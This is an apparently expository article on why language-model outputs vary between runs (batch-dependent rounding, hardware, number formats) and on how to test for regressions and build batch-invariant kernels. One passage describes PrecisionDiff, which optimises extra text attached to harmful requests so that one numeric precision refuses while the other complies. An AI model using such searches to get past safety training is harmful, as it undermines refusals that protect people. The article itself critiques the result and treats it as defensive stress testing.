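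Some of that variation could come from tools, whose output or timing may differ between runs. But in one case that the paper follows in detail, two runs diverged before the model called any tool, so tools cannot have started the difference. Qwen3-32B was adding a method to the Django web framework at temperature 0, and both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. The model then planned to search for a particular class in one run and to check the source code in the other. Its first command searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other. The run with the narrower search ended with a patch in the wrong place that broke the program's syntax, while the run with the wider search ended with a correct fix.

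Greedy decoding delayed the first difference only slightly. For DeepSWE-Preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for programming, the median position of that difference moved from token 5 at temperature 1.0 to token 56 at temperature 0. Greedy decoding again lowered accuracy, with the model's score in the same agent program falling from 31.4% to 20.4%, though the largest model scored about the same either way.

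Individual tasks change more than these totals suggest. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development agents, compared pairs of runs at temperature 0 in which nothing differed during the first attempt. Between paired runs, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail with the model M2.7, as did 104 of 820 (12.7%) with GLM-5. By the formula above, an 11.5% rate of change would move a score over all 980 tasks by less than one point. But the tasks belong to small projects, and one project's pass rate fell from 60% to 25%.

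The most recent models also vary between runs. In September 2026, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had three agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, using GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. They ran each of the six pairings of agent and model 52 times and measured AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. Within a typical pairing, AUC had a standard deviation of 0.0107, more than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairing averages. The models ran on hosted services, where random sampling, server changes and rounding all contribute to the variation, so the results do little to explain its cause.

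### Different makes of hardware

Moving a model from one manufacturer's chips to another's changes the kernels and the rounding throughout, but average scores can still be close. Roig, of Kamiwaza AI, ran seven open-weight models, one of them with 480 billion parameters, on Nvidia H200 and AMD MI300X processors, eight times per setting at temperature 0. The models answered questions about documents totalling about 32,000 tokens. Accuracy on the two platforms differed by 0.24 to 0.94 points.

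Two servers of the same make could differ nearly as much as two platforms. Qwen3-235B made up answers to 24.0% of questions about missing information on one H200 server and 21.6% on another, a gap of 2.4 points. The gap between the H200 average and the MI300X was 2.6 points. The task needs no long chain of reasoning, and these figures are averages over repeated runs, which don't show whether individual answers would match.

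One model, DeepSeek V3.1, was consistently more accurate on the H200 than on AMD's MI300X, by two to three points. Its rate of made-up answers was 14.38% on the MI300X at each of three temperatures, compared with 6.35% to 8.43% on the H200. Random variation would not keep producing the same higher rate. Roig suspects a software difference, because the AMD servers ran a version of vLLM that was about two months older. In earlier informal tests, such differences had disappeared once both platforms ran the same version.

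## How can a test tell a change in the model from numerical noise?

Showing that a model's behavior hasn't changed requires a different test from showing that the model has improved. An engineer who installs a new GPU, kernel, software library or number format needs evidence that the model's behavior is equivalent to what it was before, while a researcher with a new training method needs evidence of an improvement. Numerical noise can be mistaken for damage in the first case and for a gain in the second.

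### Why stored transcripts make poor tests

A common way to test software is to save its output, change something, run it again and compare. For a language model, this means storing transcripts for a set of prompts and flagging any new transcript that differs.

Most of these alarms are false. When Du and colleagues switched number formats on HumanEval, a transcript test would have raised 121 alarms for Qwen2.5-3B, but 117 of them were for problems whose pass-or-fail result stayed the same. With a long-reasoning model, nearly every transcript may change.

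The engineer also can't tell from the amount of changed text whether a mismatch matters, because that amount depends mostly on where the first token changed. A harmless rounding difference and a broken kernel can both turn "So" into "Thus" at token 50 and alter everything after it. A transcript test can also miss real faults. If a fault cuts the margin between the top two tokens from 6 to 4 at many steps, greedy decoding still picks the same tokens and the transcripts match.

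Auditors face the same problem. Du and colleagues point out that a replica running in a different number format may fail to reproduce a logged answer.

### Forced replay

Forced replay prevents the cascade because neither system generates the tokens it continues from. The engineer feeds both systems the same fixed sequence, usually a prompt and an answer that the old system generated earlier, and records their logits for the next token at each position. Both systems then receive the next token of the stored sequence, regardless of their logits. Because the preceding text is always the same, any difference in the logits comes from the systems.

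Qin and colleagues used this design to compare decode with prefill. One engine generated a response of fixed length, and a separate engine then processed the prompt with longer and longer stretches of that response. They counted only exact matches, which suits a test of determinism, but an engineer testing an upgrade also needs to know how large each difference is.

The invented numbers below show why. The margin is the logit of the old system's top token minus the logit of its closest rival.

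| Position | Margin, old system | Margin, new system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.00 | 4.98 | −0.02 |
| 41 | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| 42 | 6.00 | 4.10 | −1.90 |

A transcript test would flag position 41, where a tiny change flips a near-tie, and the rest of the comparison would be useless. Position 42 is more worrying because the margin has changed far more than at the neighbouring positions, even though the new system still ranks the same token first.

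Margins and log-probabilities are better measures than raw logits, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The average signed change also matters, because rounding differences should mostly cancel out over thousands of positions, while a fault may push the probabilities in one direction.

*DiFR* (2025) applies a related method to sampled text, checking each token of an answer against the prediction of a trusted reference system that uses the same random seed. A correct server should nearly always pick the same token, except where the random draw falls close to a boundary between two tokens. Using at most 300 output tokens, the method detected a model with weights cut to 4 bits with an AUC above 0.999, which means it almost always gave a faulty output a more suspicious score than a correct one. Cutting weights to 4 bits is a large change, so subtler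 faults would probably take more tokens to detect.

Forced replay can miss faults in two parts of the system. Many implementations process the stored answer in one prefill pass, which is fast but skips the decode kernels that produce answers in normal use. To test those kernels, the engineer has to feed in the stored tokens one at a time. Replay also stops at the logits, so it can't find a fault in the code that picks a token from them. Checking the chosen tokens against a reference, as *DiFR* does, tests that code.

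### Setting a tolerance with an A/A comparison

The engineer still has to decide how large a difference is acceptable, and can base that tolerance on an A/A comparison, which tests a system against itself. The engineer replays the same sequences on the old system several times and records how much the log-probabilities differ between runs. The tolerance could be the 99th percentile of those differences. The new system passes if its differences from the old one are within the tolerance.

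Two identical A/A runs on an otherwise idle server may match in every bit, which would set the tolerance to zero and make almost any new kernel fail. The runs should therefore cover the variation that users already experience, such as different batch sizes, restarts and machines. If the old system's answers already vary by some amount, a new system that differs from it by the same amount has not made matters worse.

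The tolerance also depends on the model. A tolerance suited to a dense model would constantly reject a mixture-of-experts model like the one Yu and colleagues tested, because changes in which experts are used make its log-probabilities vary much more.

If inference were exactly repeatable, a test could use a tolerance of zero for any change that should not alter the arithmetic. Gond and colleagues call this repeatability essential for integration testing in large systems.

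### Checking that accuracy has not fallen

A small numerical difference doesn't guarantee that the model solves as many problems as before. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, test this directly by comparing the old and new systems' results on each question. Questions that both systems get right, or both get wrong, don't show which is better. Let b be the number of questions that only the old system gets right, and c the number that only the new one gets right. If the two are equally accurate, each of these b + c questions is like a fair coin toss, so b should be close to half of b + c. The engineer can calculate the exact probability, in that case, of a b at least as large as the one observed. This is a one-sided version of McNemar's test (1947).

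Kübler and colleagues applied it to several models on up to 25,282 benchmark questions. The table shows results for Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. The baseline ran in BF16 on eight H100 GPUs and scored 42.43%. The p-value is the chance of seeing a loss at least this large if accuracy had not changed.

| Change | Questions whose result flipped | Change in accuracy, points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same command again) | 1.31% | +0.02 | 0.63 |
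| One GPU instead of eight | 2.40% | +0.01 | 0.56 |
| A100 GPUs instead of H100s | 2.73% | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| Different inference engine | 2.76% | +0.08 | 0.79 |
| FP8 version of the model | 8.71% | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| KV cache and attention in FP8 | 9.03% | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 12.63% | −1.73 | below 10⁻¹⁴ |

The first row is an A/A comparison, a simple rerun in which the results on about 330 questions changed but the score hardly moved. Switching to new hardware or a new engine changed about twice as many results, so a simple rerun understates the noise a harmless change can cause.

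The number of flips is a poor measure of damage. The FP8 model and the FP8 cache flipped almost the same share of questions, but the FP8 model's gains and losses cancelled out. With the FP8 cache, about 1,240 questions went from right to wrong and about 1,040 went from wrong to right. The FP8 cache would still have passed a test that allowed any loss under two points.

A high p-value does not prove that two systems are equivalent, because a small test may miss a real loss. To test for equivalence, an engineer can choose the largest acceptable loss in advance, then check whether the confidence interval rules out anything worse. If a share D of N questions flips, the standard error of the difference between two equally accurate systems is √(D/N). For the A100s, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.06 points to a gain of 0.34, so any loss is probably very small. With only 500 questions, the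 same flip rate would give an interval of ±1.4 points, and the 11.5% flip rate that *WatchPoint* found between paired agent runs would give ±3 points.

Equivalence tests therefore need many questions, but engineers can leave out those that never flip. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama ten times at a temperature of 0.3 on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and dropped the ones it always got right or always got wrong. This removed nearly half the benchmark but kept 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights and 89% of those caused by the FP8 cache. The smaller set is good for finding damage, but scores on it can't be compared with published scores.

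### Searching for inputs that expose a difference

A change in number format may matter only on unusual inputs, which benchmarks of ordinary questions can miss. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PrecisionDiff, a tool that looks for such inputs. It loads the same weights in two formats and gives both copies a request that a safety-trained model should refuse. It then adjusts extra text attached to the request to look for a version that one copy refuses and the other complies with.

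With 50 requests and four models of 7 billion parameters, the search succeeded for an average of 84% of requests between BF16 and FP16, and for 99.5% between 16-bit and 8-bit integers. As a control, the researchers loaded both copies in the same format, and the outputs were identical in every bit. When they swapped the roles of BF16 and FP16 in a shorter search, it still succeeded for 52% to 72% of requests, so neither format is inherently safe.

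Wang and colleagues conclude that more than two-thirds of harmful queries can get past a model's safety training "solely by changing inference precision". This overstates the result, because every successful input also contains text that the tool optimised for the purpose. Random search found such an input for only 2% of requests on one model and none on another. The 84% therefore shows that a targeted search can usually find an input on which the formats disagree, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary requests would be affected. These inputs are probably so close to the point where the reply changes that a different batch size could also change it, though the paper doesn't test this.

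An engineer can still use these inputs as a stress test. If a new format changes the reply on many of them, the safety evaluation from the old format may not apply to the new one and is worth repeating.

### Three bugs that evaluations missed

Numerical noise can also hide real faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude models worse at times during August and early September 2025. Two had little to do with rounding. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and, after a routine load-balancing change, 16% in the worst hour. The other occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer.

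The third bug grew out of a precision problem. In December 2024, engineers found that servers using Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. The models computed probabilities in BF16, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, moved some operations to FP32 for speed. Two steps that should have agreed on the most probable token disagreed because they ran at different precision, so the token could disappear from the candidates. The engineers added a workaround.

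In August 2025, Anthropic fixed the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic switched to an exact method and moved some other operations to FP32, which made inference slightly less efficient.

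Users began complaining in early August, before Anthropic's evaluations had detected the problems, but the company didn't open an investigation until late that month. Anthropic says the delay occurred because its evaluations were noisy, Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three bugs also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, which looked like random variation.

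A benchmark score can miss bad tokens because the model can recover from them. A token-level test should be more sensitive. Forced replay might have caught the nonsensical tokens if their probabilities were already wrong in the logits. It would probably have missed the third bug, which arose when the server selected tokens. Checking the selected tokens at realistic batch sizes could have found that bug. Neither test would have caught the routing error if engineers had run it only on a correctly configured test server. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run quality checks continuously on its production systems.

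### Two sources of noise in a benchmark score

A researcher who claims an improvement has to deal with two kinds of noise. The model may give different answers to the same question, and a different set of questions might have been easier or harder for it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates them with the law of total variance. Let A be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, x the question, and ε everything that varies between repeated answers:

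Var(A) = Var_x(E_ε[A]) + E_x(Var_ε[A])

The first term is the variance between questions in how often the model succeeds. The second is the average variance between answers to one question. If p_i is the chance of solving question i and p̄ the average of these chances, the equation becomes

p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/N) Σ (p_i − p̄)² + (1/N) Σ p_i(1 − p_i)

Suppose a model solves half the questions 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. Its average is 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Differences between questions account for 0.04 of this, and differences between repeated answers to the same question account for 0.17.

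Averaging K runs per question divides only the second term by K. The standard error of the score is then

SE = √( (V_questions + V_answers / K) / N )

With 500 questions, this example gives 2.0 points for one run and 1.1 points for ten. More runs can't bring the figure below 0.9 points, because only more questions reduce the first term. A researcher who cares only about these exact questions can ignore that term, but most benchmarks are meant to measure a broader ability.

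Rounding differences belong to the second term because they change the model's answer to the same question. They are easy to overlook with greedy decoding, because ten runs on one fixed configuration may give identical scores even though a different GPU would have produced a different score.

Lowering the temperature does not solve the problem either. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that the total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2. Most of it came from variation among repeated answers to the same question at 0.8, and from the choice of questions at 0.2. Answers vary less between runs at the lower temperature, but the score still depends on which questions the benchmark contains.

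### Comparing systems question by question

Two models usually find the same questions hard. If both answer the same benchmark, some of the luck in the choice of questions affects them equally and cancels out in the difference between their scores. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by working with each question's results:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same questions. An unpaired comparison leaves it out and so overstates the noise.

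Wang measured these quantities for more than 100,000 pairs of models. For most benchmarks, the paired variance was close to p(1 − p), half that of an unpaired comparison. The standard error of the difference between two models is therefore about the same as that of one model's score, which is useful for judging published results that lack error bars.

In most cases, variation between repeated answers to the same question caused more of the remaining noise than the choice of questions did. On MATH500, with about 1,000 answers per question, the standard error from questions was typically less than half the standard error from answers. Averaging several runs is worthwhile in such cases. Without pairing or averaging, two models that score around 50% on HumanEval's 164 problems need to differ by 11 points to pass the usual 5% significance test. Either technique alone lowers this threshold to 8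 points, and both together lower it to between 2 and 4.

The gain can be even larger when the two models are closely related. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model, using the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In a paired comparison of single attempts, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging over five consecutive training checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

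These measurements all come from benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong, and they rely on the questions being independent. Average accuracy can also be a poor guide to performance in practice, because models that are right 60% and 90% of the time on every question could both approach 100% if users took a majority vote over many answers.

### A two-point gain on 500 questions

Suppose two systems each score about 80% on the same 500 questions, and that exactly one of them is right on 10% of the questions. The standard error of the difference between their scores is

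unpaired: √( 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 500 ) = 2.5 points

paired: √( 0.10 / 500 ) = 1.4 points

Now suppose the new system scores two points higher, winning 30 of the 50 questions on which the two systems disagree and losing 20. The gain is 0.8 standard errors without pairing and 1.4 with it, so neither comparison establishes an improvement. If each system were equally likely to win each of those 50 questions, the new one would still win 30 or more about 10% of the time. To establish an improvement, the gain would have to be about 2.8 points with pairing or about 5 without it.

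More questions would help, but the researcher would need about 1,960 of them for an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point gain. More runs may be cheaper. An A/A comparison shows whether they would work, because two runs of the same system can disagree only through noise in the answers. Say that each system disagrees with itself on 8% of questions from one run to the next. Then 0.08 of the paired variance of 0.10 comes from repeated answers, and only 0.02 comes from the questions. With ten runs of each system, the standard error falls to

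√( (0.02 + 0.08/10) / 500 ) = 0.75 points

A two-point gain would now be 2.7 standard errors, which is good evidence. If repeat runs of each system differed on only 1% of questions, the standard error would be 1.35 points after ten runs, and the researcher would need more questions rather than more runs.

### Claimed gains within the noise

Many published gains in mathematical reasoning rested on weaker comparisons than these. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models with 20 random seeds each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on AIME'24. The upper figure is more likely a range between best and worst runs, since the standard deviation can't exceed 9.1 points if the answers to the 30 problems are independent. The paper's results table shows no standard deviation above 8.9 for AIME'24.

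Hardware and software added to the variation. Across five computing clusters, AIME'24 scores differed by up to 8 points for one small model and 6 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, even when averaged over several seeds. Chance could explain much of this. With ten seeds per cluster and a standard deviation of 6 points per run, the best and worst of five averages would typically differ by about 4 points. Switching between two evaluation programs didn't change one model's score but lowered another's from 22.2% to 17.7%. Such programs can differ in their prompts and in how they extract the answer, so this drop may have nothing to do with rounding.

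Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested published models under the same conditions, with ten seeds on the small benchmarks. Several were versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B that other groups had trained further with reinforcement learning. The original model scored 28.7% on AIME'24 and 22.3% on AIME'25. The table shows each later model's gain over the original in percentage points. The standard errors, calculated from the published standard deviations, cover only the noise from repeated answers.

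| Model | Gain on AIME'24 | Standard error | Gain on AIME'25 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | 0.2 | 2.4 | −1.0 | 2.1 |
| Open-RS3 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| II-Thought | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| STILL-3 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| FastCuRL | 7.6 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 | 2.6 | 8.0 | 2.1 |

The gains of 10 to 15 points reported for Open-RS on several benchmarks did not hold up. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly, and that the other gains on AIME'24 are within the original model's chance variation in score.

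That range is the right standard for a claim based on a single run, but it is too strict for an average of ten runs. By the standard errors in the table, the AIME'24 gains of STILL-3 and FastCuRL are larger than variation between repeated answers would explain. Their gains shrank on AIME'25, a new set of 30 problems. The paper interprets this as overfitting to the older test, but with so few problems, the choice of questions could explain some of the drop.

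The study found that some of the progress was real rather than noise. OpenThinker, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a stronger model's written-out reasoning, scored 30.5% on AIME'24, up from 12.3% for the model it started from. It also gained 19 points on AIME'25.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small benchmarks. In later statistical work, Wang supports repeated runs but criticises benchmark reports that use the spread between runs as their only error bar, because that spread leaves out the noise from the choice of questions. Ten seeds on AIME'24 give a good estimate of a model's score on those 30 problems, but a much rougher estimate of its ability in contest mathematics.

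### A short protocol

For every run, testers should save:

- the exact prompt tokens, chat template, sampling settings, seeds and output limit
- the hardware, number of GPUs, number format, software versions, batch sizes and cache settings
- the output tokens and their log-probabilities
- the result on each question, since totals alone do not allow a paired comparison

Results for each question also give a much better estimate of the noise between runs. In Wang's simulation of five runs on 100 questions, the usual estimate, which is the variance of the five total scores, was about 500 times as variable as an estimate built from each question's variance.

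| Question | Comparison | Runs | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the arithmetic changed more than usual? | Forced replay of old against new, with A/A replays as the yardstick | Several A/A replays that cover normal batch sizes, restarts and machines | Differences within the A/A range and no consistent shift in one direction |
| Does the server still select tokens correctly? | Sampled tokens against a trusted reference with the same seed | At least a few hundred tokens for each configuration and batch size | No more mismatches than in the A/A runs |
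| Has accuracy fallen? | Paired results of old and new | One run of each on thousands of questions, plus an A/A rerun | A confidence interval that rules out any loss above a limit set in advance |
| Is a new method better on these exact questions? | Average scores over new seeds | At least ten per system for 30 to 40 questions | A gain of about two standard errors, counting noise from answers |
| Is it better on questions of this kind? | Paired results, averaged over seeds | Enough that the questions cause most of the remaining noise | A gain of about two standard errors, counting both kinds of noise, and preferably a second benchmark |

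## How does batch-invariant inference make outputs repeatable?

Batch-invariant inference stops other requests from changing a request's rounding errors, though the errors remain. The kernels must add up the request's numbers in the same order regardless of how many other requests share the batch or how the server divides up the request.

### The requirement

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORUN*, define the first half of this requirement formally. Let F_n be a kernel that processes a batch X of n requests, and let F_n(X)_i be its result for the request x_i in position i. The kernel is batch-invariant if

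F_n(X)_i = F_m(X′)_j whenever x_i = x′_j

for all batch sizes n and m and all positions i and j. The results must be equal in every bit. Most ordinary kernels already satisfy the condition when n = m, so a request can change places within a batch of fixed size without changing its result. The trouble starts when the size changes.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d, on a GPU with two cores. If the row is alone in the batch, an ordinary kernel gives half of it to each core and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch has four rows, each core takes whole rows and computes ((a + b) + c) + d.

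A batch-invariant kernel uses one of these orders at both batch sizes. Always splitting the row adds unnecessary work when the batch is full, while never splitting it leaves a core idle when there is only one row.

Much of a model needs no redesign because pointwise operations, such as multiplying each number by a weight, compute each output from a single position and so have no sum whose order could change. Thinking Machines treats all such operations in PyTorch, the software library it used, as safe. It notes that some CPU kernels are an exception because they use different instructions for different parts of an array, and these may round differently. That leaves normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, which all involve reductions.

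### Normalisation and matrix multiplication

RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation, rescales the list of numbers x_1 to x_d that represents a token:

y_i = w_i x_i / √( (x_1² + … + x_d²) / d )

The only reduction in RMSNorm is the sum of squares. Thinking Machines gives each token's row to one core, which computes the whole sum. If there are more rows than cores, each core works through several rows, and no row's sum changes. If there are fewer rows than cores, an ordinary kernel might split each row to keep every core busy, but the batch-invariant kernel leaves some cores idle. This adds little time because a small batch finishes quickly. When Zhao and colleagues timed one decode step of Qwen3-235B, batch-invariant RMSNorm added 0.20 milliseconds in total, while each of the four groups of matrix multiplications added between 8.6 and 19.2 milliseconds.

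A batch-invariant kernel can add 8,192 numbers in a different order from 4,096, because the length of the row depends on the model and not on the batch.

A matrix multiplication kernel cuts the output into tiles and gives each tile to a core. Thinking Machines compiles a single configuration, with one tile size, one tensor-core instruction and no split-K, and uses it for every batch size. A request's row then goes through the same additions whether the rest of its tile is full or empty.

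This kernel was about 20% slower than cuBLAS, though Thinking Machines had not optimised it. The slowdown was greatest at very small batch sizes, where most of each tile is empty and there are too few tiles to keep the whole GPU busy. The slowdown also rises and falls as the batch grows. With tiles 128 rows high, for example, a batch of 129 needs a second, almost empty row of tiles. An ordinary library can reduce this waste by switching to another tile size.

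Thinking Machines argues that the loss is usually tolerable because a model's layers are wide. An output with 16,384 columns gives 128 tiles of 128 columns even for a single request, which is enough to occupy most GPUs without splitting any sums. But the 20% figure does not apply to every matrix shape. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant matrix multiplication could be up to 36 times slower than the standard kernel. The gap grew with longer sums and shrank with wider outputs.

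### Attention over a growing cache

Attention is the hardest case because its sums run over all the tokens so far. For one token, it computes a weighted average of the value vectors v_1 to v_n stored in the KV cache:

o = ( e^(s_1) v_1 + … + e^(s_n) v_n ) / ( e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n) )

Here s_j is a score for how relevant token j is. The server may add the terms of each sum in an order that depends on the batch and on how it has divided the request. For outputs to be repeatable, it must use the same order for the 1,000th token whether it computes that token in prefill, with nothing in the cache, or in decode, with the 999 earlier tokens stored.

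The first step is to lay out the cache consistently. In the earlier example of a 128-token prompt, the kernel handled 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones separately, which produced five blocks instead of four. Thinking Machines avoids this by writing the new tokens' entries into the cache before the attention kernel starts. The kernel then reads one list of 128 entries and always splits it after entries 32, 64 and 96.

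The second step is to fix the size of each split. Suppose the cache holds 1,000 tokens. An ordinary kernel divides them evenly among a number of cores that depends on load.

| Cores used for the request | Ordinary splits | Fixed-size splits |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 250, 250, 250, 250 | 256, 256, 256, 232 |
| Two | 500, 500 | 256, 256, 256, 232 |
| One | 1,000 | 256, 256, 256, 232 |

With four ordinary splits, token 251's contribution to one of the sums goes into the second partial sum, but with two splits it goes into the first, along with the contributions of the first 250 tokens. The intermediate totals are therefore different and round differently. The last stage also changes, because combining four partial sums takes three additions and combining two takes one.

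With fixed-size splits, the kernel always computes the same four partial sums:

- P₁ from tokens 1 to 256
- P₂ from tokens 257 to 512
- P₃ from tokens 513 to 768
- P₄ from tokens 769 to 1,000

A batch-invariant kernel combines partial sums in a fixed order, such as ((P₁ + P₂) + P₃) + P₄, and also keeps the order of additions within each partial sum. Four cores can compute the partial sums at once, or one core can compute them in turn, without changing any of these additions.

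The kernel needs to fix the size of the splits, because fixing only their number lets the cuts move. With four equal splits, it would cut the cache after tokens 250, 500 and 750 when generating the 1,000th token, but after tokens 300, 600 and 900 if the server later processed the same token as part of a 1,200-token prompt. With a fixed size of 256 tokens, the cuts that affect this token fall after tokens 256, 512 and 768 both times. Later tokens don't affect its sums because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. As the answer grows, the first three splits stay the same while the fourth fills up, and token 1,025 starts a fifth.

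Batch-dependent splits are easy to write by accident. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, examined 83 published kernels that AI agents had written and found that 19 were not batch-invariant. One attention kernel calculates the number of splits from the batch size. For requests with long caches, it uses 64 splits for a request processed alone, five for each request in a batch of 16, and two for each in a batch of 64. The usual tests accept any result close enough to a reference, so a kernel whose results depend on the batch can still pass.

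Some systems avoid the problem by never splitting attention, which is slow when the cache is long. The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang do this, according to *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that keeps fixed-size splits instead. For its V4 model, DeepSeek replaced split attention with a pair of kernels, the first of which handles the rounds of work that fill the whole GPU (*DeepSeek V4 Infra*, 2026).

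### Keeping the choice of kernel fixed

Two kernels can each be batch-invariant and still round the same sum differently. If the inference engine picks between them based on batch size, the output depends on the batch again. Using one configuration for everything, as Thinking Machines does for matrix multiplication, avoids this but gives up the faster alternatives.

Xin and colleagues found no way to tell from the source code which kernels would produce the same bits. In one attention kernel, using a different tile width changed 31 of 32 log-probabilities. But all 18 tuned configurations for the expert layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, produced the same bits as the configuration that SGLang's deterministic mode uses.

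Detent therefore prevents the batch from affecting which kernels run, rather than relying on different kernels to produce identical results. It analyses the code that selects kernels, finds the few values through which the batch affects the choice, and replaces them with constants before the server starts. Llama-3.1-70B needed six such constants and Qwen3-30B-A3B needed nine. The kernels still have to be batch-invariant.

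### A thousand identical answers

Thinking Machines got 80 different texts in 1,000 replies to its Feynman prompt with ordinary kernels, but only one with batch-invariant kernels. The model uses a mixture of experts, so the result also shows that expert switching need not be a separate problem. If the router's inputs are bitwise identical, it sends each token to the same experts.

The test used only one prompt, so it varied the batch size more than the mix of requests. Thinking Machines' released code also lacked the changes needed for fixed-size attention splits, which the company planned to add later.

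To measure speed, Thinking Machines sent 1,000 requests to Qwen3-8B on a single GPU, with replies of 90 to 110 tokens.

| Version | Time | Relative to default |
|---|---|---|
| Default vLLM | 26 seconds | 1.0 |
| First deterministic version | 55 seconds | 2.1 |
| With an improved attention kernel | 42 seconds | 1.6 |

Thinking Machines attributes much of the slowdown to an attention component that was not yet well optimised in vLLM. The figures are a poor estimate of the slowdown for reasoning models, because split attention matters most with long caches, and replies of about 100 tokens are too short to produce them.

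Gond and colleagues object to batch-invariant inference because it runs every request on slower kernels, including requests that don't need repeatable output. These kernels also lack the optimisations that make large batches efficient, and engineers have to maintain them as a second set just for determinism.

### One tree of additions for any number of GPUs

With batch-invariant kernels alone, results can still depend on the number of GPUs, because tensor parallelism groups some sums differently on two GPUs than on four.

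In November 2025, Zhang and colleagues presented tree-based invariant kernels, which arrange all the additions in one fixed binary tree. Suppose a sum consists of eight parts, k₁ to k₈, each the result for one tile. The kernels always compute

((k₁ + k₂) + (k₃ + k₄)) + ((k₅ + k₆) + (k₇ + k₈))

Only the place where each addition happens depends on the number of GPUs.

| GPUs | Parts on each GPU | Additions within GPUs | Additions between GPUs |
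|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

With two GPUs, the first computes the left half of the expression, the second computes the right half, and they then perform the middle addition. With four, each computes one of the innermost pairs.

Zhang and colleagues prove by induction that this works for any number of GPUs that is a power of two. Let T be the tree sum of N parts, and let L_1 to L_C be the equal, consecutive shares of C GPUs. The claim is that

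T(k_1, …, k_N) = T( T(L_1), …, T(L_C) )

With one GPU, both sides are the same calculation. With C GPUs, the tree's last addition adds the sum of the first half of the parts to the sum of the second half, and each half belongs to C/2 GPUs. If the claim holds for C/2 GPUs, it holds for each half, and since the last addition is the same on both sides, it also holds for C GPUs. It therefore holds for two GPUs, then four, then eight, and so on. Both sides perform the same additions in the same grouping, so the results match in every bit. On real hardware, this also requires each part to come out the same whichever GPU computes it, and additions between GPUs to round the same way as additions within them.

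The number of parts isn't always a power of two. One layer of Qwen3-1.7B, for example, has sums of 6,144 products, which make 24 parts of 256. The kernel can first add the parts in groups of three, leaving eight subtotals for the tree. This works as long as no group is divided between two GPUs.

Within a GPU, the kernel processes the parts in sequence and stores one sum for each level of the tree. When a second sum arrives at a level, the kernel adds the two and carries the result to the next level, like a binary counter. Keeping a single running total instead would change the order of addition.

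Zhang and colleagues also had to write their own code for adding results across GPUs. Nvidia's communication library adds results in a tree between machines, but in a chain among the GPUs inside one machine. In their version with four GPUs, numbered 0 to 3, GPU 1 sends its result to GPU 0 while GPU 3 sends its result to GPU 2. GPU 2 then sends the combined result to GPU 0, which computes the total and sends it back to the others.

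The tests used two sets of competition mathematics problems, with one, two, four and eight GPUs and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32, for a total of 12 configurations. The 32-billion-parameter model did not fit on one GPU, so it was tested in only nine configurations. All runs used random sampling with a fixed seed, and the Qwen models could generate up to 8,192 tokens. The table gives the average number of different outputs per AIME'24 problem on L40S GPUs.

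| Model | Configurations | Ordinary BF16 | Batch-invariant kernels | With tree-based kernels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12 | 12.00 | 7.87 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 12 | 12.00 | 7.97 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12 | 9.60 | 7.20 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 9.00 | 6.90 | 1 |

With the tree-based kernels, the five highest token probabilities also matched exactly at every position.

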